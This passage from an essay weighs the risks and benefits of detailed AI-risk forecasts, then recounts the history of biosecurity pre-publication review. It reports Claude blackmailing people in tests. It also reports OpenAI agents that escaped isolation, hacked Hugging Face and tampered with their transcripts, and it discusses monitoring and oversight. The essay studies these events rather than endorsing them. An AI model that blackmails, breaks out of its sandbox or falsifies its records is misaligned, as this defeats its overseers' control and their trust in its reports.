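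The researchers then tried several remedies. Training Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar tests cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by training Claude to give people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas. In a separate experiment, they trained Claude on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has entirely avoided blackmail in the test.

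These results show that training can remove the behaviour, but they don't prove that science fiction caused it. Good examples can correct bad behaviour whatever its cause, and the advice conversations worked very well although they had nothing to do with fictional villains. To test the explanation directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without stories of evil AI and see whether it blackmailed people less. The filtered model in Tice's experiment is the closest anyone has come to this, but it was far too small for the blackmail test.

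*AI 2027* can't have contributed to Claude Opus 4's blackmail, because the scenario came out in April 2025 and the model's training data ended in March.

### How much can one forecast add?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded to this worry in a 2025 post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to share its developers' concern for animals, although most people who write on the internet care less about them. The group also expects companies to put a growing share of their computing power into training models by trial and error on hard problems. In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-4 gets its bad goals from this kind of training, which rewards success above everything else, rather than from stories.

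In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained Claude on fake documents about its own behaviour. Documents saying that Claude often cheated by exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored made it more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

This argument is only partly right. In Tice's experiment, the model pretrained on good examples and the one pretrained on ordinary text still differed by 25 percentage points after identical post-training, so pretraining can have lasting effects. A commenter on the post thought that an AI might fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations its post-training hadn't covered. Anthropic later explained the blackmail in much the same way. Automated AI research would probably put AI systems in many unfamiliar situations, including some that resemble Agent-4's.

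The group's other main argument is that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean", and rough arithmetic supports this. A forecast of 40,000 words is about 50,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI, equal to 110,000 such forecasts, and got a rise of six points on one set of questions and none on the other. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, one forecast would be one part in 200 million. Even if summaries and arguments about it multiplied that a thousandfold, the share would be 2,000 times smaller than in the experiment.

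The arithmetic could mislead if a model's behaviour depends on the absolute amount of a certain kind of text rather than its share of the total. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. A forecast might also have more influence than its length suggests if a model identified with one of its characters. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that this could happen if its scenario proved eerily accurate, though it doesn't expect it to be that accurate. An expert it consulted was more worried about texts that describe a particular model by name, because a later model might think it is that model. On this view, transcripts of Claude misbehaving are a bigger risk than a story about the fictional Agent-4.

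One more forecast probably changes a model's behaviour too little to measure. All the writing about dangerous AI together might matter, but a single author can't do much about that by keeping quiet. Turner came to a similar view after Kokotajlo asked him to make clear that he wasn't telling people to stop writing about misaligned AI. Turner at first refused, saying that whether such writing did more harm than good was an empirical question. He then added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship wouldn't make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens.

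### Cheap remedies

An author's easiest precaution is to add a canary string, a long, unique code that marks a document for exclusion from AI training data. Researchers introduced these codes in 2022 to keep test questions out of training data, and Anthropic now adds them to the transcripts it publishes. They work only if developers filter for them, as *Keeping content out of AI training datasets* points out. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the original code, so documents containing it had got into their training data. Google chooses not to filter by canary strings and looks for the test questions themselves. That method catches copies of the questions that lack the code, but it wouldn't catch a forecast. Adding a code takes a minute and could help if developers later decide to filter for it, but it wouldn't keep out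 reviews and summaries that omit it.

Developers can filter by subject instead, which also catches unmarked text, but a model needs some knowledge of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. According to the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a model that had never come across cheating on tasks might cheat less at first, but would be more likely to become misaligned if it discovered cheating during later training. A narrower filter, aimed at discussions of security measures, makes more sense. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that removing these discussions would force an AI system to work out for itself how to get round the measures, and its mistakes could expose it. By that reasoning, developers have more reason to filter out details of how they monitor their models than the plot of *AI 2027*.

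Developers could also keep the stories but label them during training as examples of bad behaviour. Transformer notes that a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the harmful text to work, whereas a model might learn from the labels to recognise similar unlabelled stories.

Adding good examples has the best evidence. In Tice's experiment it worked far better than filtering, and nearly as well when the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining. A company could therefore use it on an existing model without retraining from scratch. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

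*Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that more capable models might notice that their makers planted the examples, and come to distrust them. This is speculation so far, but the effect couldn't have shown up in small models. Forecasters can also supply examples of well-behaved AI. The AI Futures Project said in its reply that it was writing a new branch of its scenario with especially well-aligned AI systems, though by its own argument that branch would also be a tiny addition to the training data.

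## What good do public warnings do?

Writers who warn about automated AI research hope to give governments time to prepare and to make claims that others can check later. They also hope to make public what only the labs know, and to show rival developers that others would like to slow down too. These aims may not require a forecast as long as *AI 2027*. In 2026, a three-paragraph petition, a technical paper and a second long scenario came out within three months of one another, so they can be roughly compared.

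That July, OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done. This complicates the comparison, because people issuing later warnings could cite a real case, and later policies may have been a response to that case rather than to any warning.

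### Time to prepare

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should prepare now because they would have no time later. The paper has 22 authors. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

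The paper's figures on automation come largely from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Extrapolating from METR's time horizons, the paper tentatively suggests that AI systems will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

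The paper then estimates what would happen after full automation. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers, or better ones, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A quantity called *r* measures the balance between these two effects. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

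Based on the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A government that began drafting a law when the acceleration started might still be drafting it 17 months later.

The calculation is fragile. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for *r* extends below 1, and a value below 1 would mean no explosion. The formula also leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, and the paper calls the evidence on computing power mixed. But the case for preparing doesn't require the central estimate to be right, only a serious chance that events will move faster than legislation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave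 the preparations to later AI systems.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider three kinds of power:

- Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. These include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of algorithmic improvement, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.
- Independent supervisors would work inside certain companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants.
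- Data centre operators, AI companies and governments would prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads, and companies might have to meet safety conditions before scaling up.

They add that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

The paper makes this case in about eight pages, without a storyline or an account of how to steal a model. Parts of it might still encourage a race. It suggests that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, although it immediately warns that rivals might strike first. A defence ministry that wanted a reason to hurry could find one in this paper as easily as in *AI 2027*.

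### What only the labs know

Anthropic chose to publish the figures that the paper relies on. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. Outsiders therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose.

METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, depending on how METR estimated the difficulty of the test questions. METR concluded that growth in training computing power couldn't explain the change, but the redacted public version of the assessment omits the specific evidence for this.

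OpenAI was less forthcoming about the Hugging Face incident, if Daniel Kokotajlo is right. He told a Senate subcommittee that there had been several such swarms of agents (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). METR could investigate only one of them, and had six days on site.

A detailed forecast can't supply the missing data, but it can help people interpret whatever data is released. *AI 2027* had published a month-by-month path for the speed-up due to AI, so the forecasters could say that METR's estimate put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Without such a path, the estimate would have been much harder to interpret. This benefit comes from the dates and the progress multiplier, so the forecast would still provide it without plot elements such as Agent-4 and the Chinese spies.

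### Letting rivals know that others would slow down

A lab may privately want to slow down but keep racing because it doubts that its rivals feel the same way. Even if all the labs want to slow down, each may not know that the others know this. A public statement can turn these private opinions into common knowledge.

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number soon passed 1,300. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. In the statement, which Clark prints in full in *Import AI 467*, they warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of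 automated AI development."

The statement is cautiously worded. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) called it slightly vague. That vagueness probably helped more than a thousand people at competing companies agree on its three paragraphs. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gave dates that even its own authors disagreed about.

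Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the labs want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. For illustration, suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a lab that slows down alone scores 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that races alone scores highest, say 4. Each lab then scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the other would like to slow down doesn't change its best choice.

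Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner has to live with a dangerous system. Each lab should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A public statement that raises this estimate from 40% to 60% would change the lab's decision. Warnings can therefore help by convincing labs that winning is dangerous and then by showing each lab that the others are convinced. If some labs remain unconvinced, a slowdown needs inspections and penalties, and the statement calls for such tools.

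AI leaders had already said that they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, quotes conditional offers from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in February. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). But at the end of that month, Kokotajlo told the senators that these companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by then, but its agents had just hacked someone, so it had its own reasons to pause. By the autumn, each lab knew what the others were saying, but this hadn't been enough to make the labs slow down meaningfully.

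### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it by ten years.

Rodriguez and Cox describe the main step as a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions. People would then spend a decade cautiously working on alignment and spreading the technology's power more widely. Several companies in several countries would slowly keep building better systems. Kokotajlo explained in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that these companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

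*AI 2040* answers the complaint that forecasts of a race lead each side to expect the other to race. Its detail is hard to leave out, because an official who doubts that China would keep an agreement will want to know how anyone could check whether it was complying.

The length is also a drawback. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered who such documents were for, since politicians don't know or care what acausal trade is (roughly, bargaining between parties that can't communicate). Kokotajlo thought it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The following month, his group published a shorter, more conventional set of proposals for regulating American companies.

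In October Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, criticised AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions". That would be an unfair criticism of *AI 2040*.

### Which warnings reached policymakers?

The evidence of influence is clearest for the employees' statement. Within about a week, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it by name in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also cited recent cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking real organisations. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the leading labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The word "pacing" suggests a connection with the petition but doesn't prove one.

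Other short warnings have appeared in proposed legislation. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed AI safety laws. The bill's summary, *Section by Section* (2026), quotes Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Amodei predicting that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Their press release cited the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 people asked for a six-month pause. These quotations show that the sponsors found the warnings useful, but not that the warnings changed their minds.

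In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition covers Agent-4's successor in *AI 2027*, but also the AI in many older warnings. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack.

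Kokotajlo's appearance before the Senate that month is better evidence that a detailed forecast can help its author be heard by policymakers. He asked for much more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to perhaps 10%. *AI 2027* probably had something to do with his invitation. But the hearing was about rogue AI agents, and the Hugging Face incident figured prominently in it, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

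*AI 2027* and its successor, *AI 2040*, contributed to the paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper cites *AI 2027* alongside its own extrapolation to mid-2028, *AI 2040* for ideas about verifying and enforcing agreements, and the group's tabletop exercise as an example of a war game that governments could run. These citations show influence on advice to governments, but not that any government took the advice.

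The talks between the United States and China are harder to connect with any forecast. In New York in September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed rogue AI agents and the possibility of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber and biological attacks. The United States then planned to propose a system for warning China of serious AI incidents, although President Trump had said he didn't want a safety deal. Stan's account of the talks mentions no forecast, and agents had broken out of a test two months earlier, which was reason enough to discuss rogue agents.

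Warnings may still have affected how people responded to the incident. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had argued in 2025 that an alarming event would mainly help the case for a pause if people had already heard that a pause could prevent such events. Others worried that campaigning too early would use up goodwill needed for a more critical moment. Events in 2026 fit Elmore's view somewhat better. Within weeks of the hack, insiders had united behind a weaker version of a request that campaigners had made for years. We can't tell whether the insiders would have reached the idea without hearing it first.

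### What do missed dates cost?

The title of *AI 2027* was risky because Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the authors kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying.

Newspapers noticed when the group moved its dates later. The Irish Examiner reported that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. In January 2026 the group published a correction, which Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises as saying that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. This was true, and a footnote had said so from the start. But a reader who remembers only the title *AI 2027* will think they were wrong and then made excuses.

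The predicted dates then moved earlier again. On 30 September Kokotajlo told the senators that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later he and his colleagues thought it would probably happen in 2027. They had good reasons for each change, but a senator who heard all three dates might well stop listening.

titotal, the commenter who worried about investors, also asked whether people would take forecasters seriously after a bold prediction failed. Another reader argued that most people can't do much with a 10% chance of disaster, and hear it as either "it won't happen" or "it will". If they hear the second and the year passes quietly, they may dismiss later warnings too, including ones with later dates.

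On the other hand, a warning that can't be proved wrong, such as that AI might be dangerous soon, can't earn much trust. *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade it, although the grade depended on the method. Progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, but at 75% when they averaged over individual predictions, and the median prediction was at 84%. In November, METR's estimate showed that the group's newer model had erred in the opposite direction.

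Elmore thinks discussing dates is a poor way to warn people. In her view, the danger has clearly been too high for years, and the exact date doesn't change what to do. She thinks forecasts frighten newcomers and lead everyone else to quibble over the numbers. She has seen people abandon good projects that would have peaked around 2029 for quicker and worse ones. She would rather campaign for a policy, such as a pause, that makes sense whether AI takes three years or fifteen. She exempts *AI 2027* from much of this criticism because she thinks it does a lot more than give a date.

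Some people replied to her that dates matter for strategy, because they affect whether the current US administration will make the main decisions, and therefore which politicians to approach. Others pointed out that most people, including many in government, had never heard the arguments for short timelines, and that careful forecasts had already got some of them involved. A specific date can also help someone who feels vaguely that AI is inevitable and that nothing can be done.

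Participants agreed more about how precise forecasts need to be. One thought the difference between two, five and twenty years mattered a great deal, but that finer distinctions often didn't. Another, who works on policy, said that five and seven years called for identical laws. This seems right when the event is several years off. It is less convincing if AI could take over AI research within a year or so, because a regulator that takes two years to set up would come too late, and only an emergency measure would help.

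### How much detail do the benefits need?

| Benefit | What a short warning can do | What more detail adds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Give people a reason to start | The mechanism and rough dates, so that they know what to prepare |
| Claims that others can check | Very little | Dates and measurable predictions |
| Scrutiny of the labs | Add to pressure for disclosure | A path to compare the disclosed figures with |
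| Common knowledge | Most of what is needed | Little, and more for signatories to disagree about |
| Terms for a slowdown | Say that one is desirable | How each side could verify what the other is doing |

Most of the useful detail consists of trends, rough dates, the mechanism and ways to verify an agreement. None of the benefits in the table requires describing neuralese or estimating how long it would take to copy Agent-2's weights. Strategic claims are a harder case because negotiators can't discuss a race without describing it.

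The story isn't strictly necessary for any of them either, but it may get people to read the rest. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, and JD Vance was one of its readers. Hardly anyone outside the field would read a paper on the returns to research effort. *AI 2040* suggests that a forecaster's story can show rivals making a deal as well as racing, though it is too soon to know whether as many people will read it.

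## How did biologists begin to review papers for danger before publication?

If a detailed forecast can do harm as well as good, someone could check it for danger before publication. Biologists have done this with some of their own papers since the early 2000s. Most of those papers report experiments, but one of the most disputed, from 2005, was a forecast of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply. A senior health official tried to stop the paper's publication.

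### The mousepox paper

In the late 1990s a team in Canberra that included Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control plagues of mice by making the animals infertile. Instead the virus killed them, including many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that someone could make a form of smallpox that the vaccine wouldn't stop. The team took advice on whether to publish, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001.

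Critics thought the paper gave terrorists both an idea and a method. The researchers said they wanted to warn people, and their defenders argued that a specialist could have predicted much of the result from earlier papers. In Bostrom's terms, the method was a data hazard and the news that it worked was an idea hazard. An editor could have cut the method, but cutting the news would also have removed the warning to vaccine developers.

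The argument became much more urgent that autumn, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians and killed five people. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, government statements suggested that the sender was a microbiologist based in the United States. This gave the public a reason to distrust scientists as well as terrorists who might read their papers.

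### The editors' statement of 2003

In January 2003, at the urging of the American Society for Microbiology, the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop in Washington for scientists, publishers, security experts and officials. A smaller group met the next day and in February released the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) as the Journal Editors and Authors Group. The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), some government officials, and the scientists Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, who had recently published contested papers on poliovirus and smallpox. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* incorrectly called all the signatories journal editors.

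The signatories wanted journals to keep publishing enough detail for other scientists to repeat an experiment. They also asked journals to design a way to review papers that raised security concerns. They said that if an editor decided a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should change it or the journal should reject it.

These commitments conflict, because the detail that lets a colleague repeat an experiment also lets an enemy repeat it. The group offered no test for choosing between them. Nearly all its members agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but they admitted they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". Editors who wanted to refuse a paper now had their colleagues' support, but they still had to rely on their own judgement.

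The editors may also have been protecting their independence. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed government regulation.

The microbiologists' society had already begun screening papers, and its figures suggest that editors rarely saw anything worrying. Its journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. A few hundred dealt with the most dangerous germs and got an extra check, and two of those went to the society's publications board for further review. Nobody seems to have kept a comparable count for the life sciences as a whole. The society's low count could mean that dangerous papers were rare, that reviewers didn't recognise them, or that authors who expected trouble sent their work elsewhere.

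PNAS had considered a uniform procedure but dropped it because its editor was satisfied with how the journal had handled Rosengard's smallpox paper. The legal scholar Brian Gorman, in a passage reprinted in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, objects that nobody from the national security community took part in the paper's review.

### The Fink report

While the editors were drafting their statement, a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was finishing a broader study. Its report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in 2004 and proposed checking research before it began. The committee listed seven classes of experiment that called for expert discussion. They were experiments that would:

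1. make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a microbe more harmful;
4. make it spread more easily;
5. change which species it can infect;
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

Experiments in these classes would be reviewed, not automatically banned. Researchers at most large American institutions already had to submit a form describing certain genetic experiments to a local biosafety committee. Under the proposal, they would also state on that form whether their project belonged to one of the seven classes. The local committee would weigh the benefits against the danger and refer difficult cases to a national panel, and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health, who could refuse permission. Fink's committee wanted projects reviewed early because scientists talk about their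 results at meetings long before they submit a paper.

An early check would probably have missed the mousepox result. The result belongs in the first class, but the Australians had set out to make a contraceptive, and a reviewer reading their plan would have had little reason to expect a virus that overcame vaccination. To allow for surprises, the committee asked that such work be discussed before it was published in full if nobody had reviewed it earlier.

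The committee preferred to leave decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It praised the editors' statement and opposed any new official category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It argued that vague categories would frighten scientists away from work on defences, which it considered a greater risk than the occasional publication of something dangerous. It supported the Reagan administration's 1985 rule that the government should either classify basic research or leave it unrestricted. It also warned that American controls would achieve little if other countries didn't adopt them, since people all over the world had the necessary skills.

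The committee also proposed a standing board of scientists and security experts, which the Department of Health and Human Services chartered in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board had up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, along with non-voting representatives of the departments and agencies that pay for or conduct research (Shea, 2007, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*). It could advise the health secretary on individual papers but could not forbid their publication. The board didn't meet until more than a year after it was chartered, and by then the health department was already in a dispute over a paper.

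### A forecast of an attack

In *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* (2005), Stanford professor Lawrence Wein and graduate student Yifan Liu mathematically modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the milk at a single processing plant. They concluded that the attack could poison several hundred thousand people if the terrorists could get enough toxin, which Wein and Liu thought might well be possible. They wanted the government to replace its voluntary guidelines for dairies with much firmer measures. Wein also called for stronger pasteurisation in a newspaper article republished by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

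This paper is a closer parallel to *AI 2027* than any study of a virus. It had a causal mechanism, alarming numbers, a security weakness and recommendations, which Wein turned into a story in his article. It reported no experiment, so no local biosafety committee would have seen it under Fink's scheme. The journal carried out the first formal security review. According to Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, PNAS gave the paper the special review it had promised in 2003, and then planned to publish it in late May 2005.

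The government had an earlier chance to object. Wein told CBS News that Stuart Nightingale, an emergency preparedness official at the health department, had asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. Then Stewart Simonson, the assistant secretary responsible for preparedness, wrote to the Academy calling the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asking it not to publish. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* described the request as unprecedented. PNAS took the paper off its schedule on 27 May.

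Three days later the *New York Times* printed Wein's article under the headline "Got Toxic Milk?". Journalists already had copies of the paper, and other researchers had been sharing a preprint. Delaying the paper therefore kept the mathematics out of the journal for a month, while the idea reached far more people than read PNAS.

The Academy and government officials met during the month. A central uncertainty in the model was how much toxin would survive pasteurisation. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, said the Academy learned from these meetings that dairies had improved the process since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Wein thought the journal had been right to wait and listen. PNAS still published the paper at the end of June without substantive changes, and Alberts explained why in an accompanying editorial.

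### Alberts's reasons

Alberts argued in the editorial that open publication improves defences because useful ideas often come from people nobody would have thought to ask. For example, a chemist who had never worked on terrorism might invent a better test for the toxin in milk, but only after learning how fast and sensitive the test had to be. Reason's *Bioterrorism* reprints much of the editorial.

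He also argued that if only contractors working in secret studied such threats, officials might badly overestimate or underestimate them, and state governments and the public would know too little to prepare. Scientists who had read the preprint were already planning to challenge some of its conclusions. He added that a terrorist could find all the critical information with a simple Google search.

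That last point answers the worry about data hazards, but not the one about attention. In the National Academies volume, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association complained that such debates tend to end as soon as someone says that terrorists already know it all. He also worried about disturbed or malicious domestic attackers who had never thought of attacking milk, and cited research on copycat crime. That research suggests that publicity influences which methods criminals choose more than it turns people into criminals. Even so, someone who already wanted to hurt people might switch to a target they read about in a newspaper.

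The health department was not persuaded either. It responded, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, that it would have to deal with any dire consequences, not the Academy. This is a fair complaint about who should decide, since an editor gets much of the credit for an important paper and suffers little if someone misuses it. But officials have the opposite incentive, because people may blame them for an attack and will hardly ever blame them for a paper that didn't appear.

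### Did publishing the paper make milk safer?

Wein complained that there had been "no perceptible move" in government or industry towards treating food as a security problem, but there had been a good deal of movement out of public view. Detlefsen and David Acheson of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both describe it, as do Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, two critics of the paper, in a rejoinder published by the Federation of American Scientists. Leitenberg and Smith cite an internal document indicating that milk processors had quietly strengthened pasteurisation about a year before the dispute.

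| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The FDA raises the threat with the dairy industry |
| 2003 | The FDA issues voluntary security guidance for dairies |
| 2004 | A confidential government study leads dairies to tighten security |
| About mid-2004 | Processors strengthen pasteurisation |
| June 2005 | PNAS publishes Wein and Liu's paper |
| July 2005 | Four federal agencies begin assessing weaknesses with food companies that volunteer |
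| Late 2005 | The Department of Homeland Security funds work on tracing bulk milk |

The industry had also introduced new seals for milk tankers and restricted access to its plants. Much of what Wein wanted had happened before the paper came out because officials had spoken privately to the companies.

It is harder to tell whether the paper led to the measures that came afterwards. The July programme began too soon after publication for the paper to have been its main cause. Food Safety Magazine reports the grant for tracing milk but doesn't attribute it to Wein and Liu. By 2006 the Department of Homeland Security was also funding the first stage of work on a fast, cheap test for the toxin. Alberts had hoped for this kind of invention, but officials had other reasons to want one. Acheson's account of the test shows why a defence can be easier for outsiders to recommend than for the industry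 to adopt. American tankers make about a million milk deliveries a year, so a test that was wrongly positive 1% of the time would produce about 10,000 false alarms a year.

The government also did not adopt strict new rules for dairies in the months after the paper. The industry publicly denied that there was much to fix. Dairy Foods' *committed to security* quotes a joint statement by three dairy organisations calling the attack "highly unlikely or impossible" with the safeguards already in place.

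The publicity is easier to document. Detlefsen counted stories in more than 500 newspapers around the world, as well as on the main television networks, though he represented an industry that feared losing customers and so had reason to emphasize the coverage. Wein's own article would have attracted attention anyway, but the government's attempt to stop the paper gave reporters a second, more newsworthy story. No one is known to have tried the attack since, but such attacks were extremely rare before the paper too, so their absence is weak evidence that publishing it was safe.

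Publication did improve the estimate of the danger. Leitenberg and Smith argued that the model depended on three assumptions, each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more: how much toxin terrorists could make, how lethal it would be and how much of it would survive pasteurisation. If all three were a thousand times too high, the true number of victims could be a billionth of the published several hundred thousand, which is far less than one person. That case is extreme, since it needs three errors that large in the same direction, but it shows how little confidence the published figure deserved.

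Secrecy partly explains that figure. Government scientists had studied the toxin in milk as early as the 1950s and concluded that pasteurisation would destroy 99% of it. According to Detlefsen, more recent research agreed, but neither study was public, so Wein relied on measurements in other foods, which made the toxin look much hardier. Alberts had warned that the government could make this sort of mistake, but here secrecy misled an outside analyst. In *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk*, Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues (2010) noted that they knew of no available data on the question. They ran the experiment themselves and found that ordinary pasteurisation destroyed nearly all the toxin.

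An exaggerated forecast can also lead people to protect themselves in harmful ways. *Listeria*, a bacterium that sometimes gets into milk after processing, grows faster in milk pasteurised at a higher temperature. Food scientists later estimated that if every American dairy adopted the hotter process, deaths from *Listeria* in milk could rise from 18 a year to 670. Only some dairies had adopted it, so the real toll would have been much smaller. But using the hotter process meant accepting more risk from a known disease to guard against an attack that had never happened, and an inflated estimate of the attack would make that choice look better than it was.

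On this evidence, publication brought a lot of publicity, a better public estimate of the danger and perhaps some research money, but little physical protection. The private warnings worked well because a few regulators and trade associations could reach nearly everyone who needed to act. They would have worked less well if the industry had refused to cooperate, and Wein was right that publicity helps voters pressure officials who delay.

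The month of review was useful too, though PNAS didn't make full use of it. The Academy found that one of the model's most important inputs was out of date, and it could have asked Wein and Liu to add a calculation with stronger pasteurisation. That would have made the forecast more accurate without hiding anything from defenders. Simonson asked only that the paper not be published, so the two sides argued about whether it should appear rather than how to improve it.

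Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded that the editors' 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines for judging such papers. Detlefsen favoured a more formal system, proposed by Gorman, in which scientists and security officials would vet flagged papers together and authors could have a hearing if the government wanted to classify their work. Alberts suggested that the NSABB use the milk paper as a case study. The board first met on 30 June, the same week the paper came out.

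### The 1918 flu virus

The NSABB reviewed its first paper that autumn. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *Science* was about to publish their results, while *Nature* was publishing the last three of the virus's eight gene sequences.

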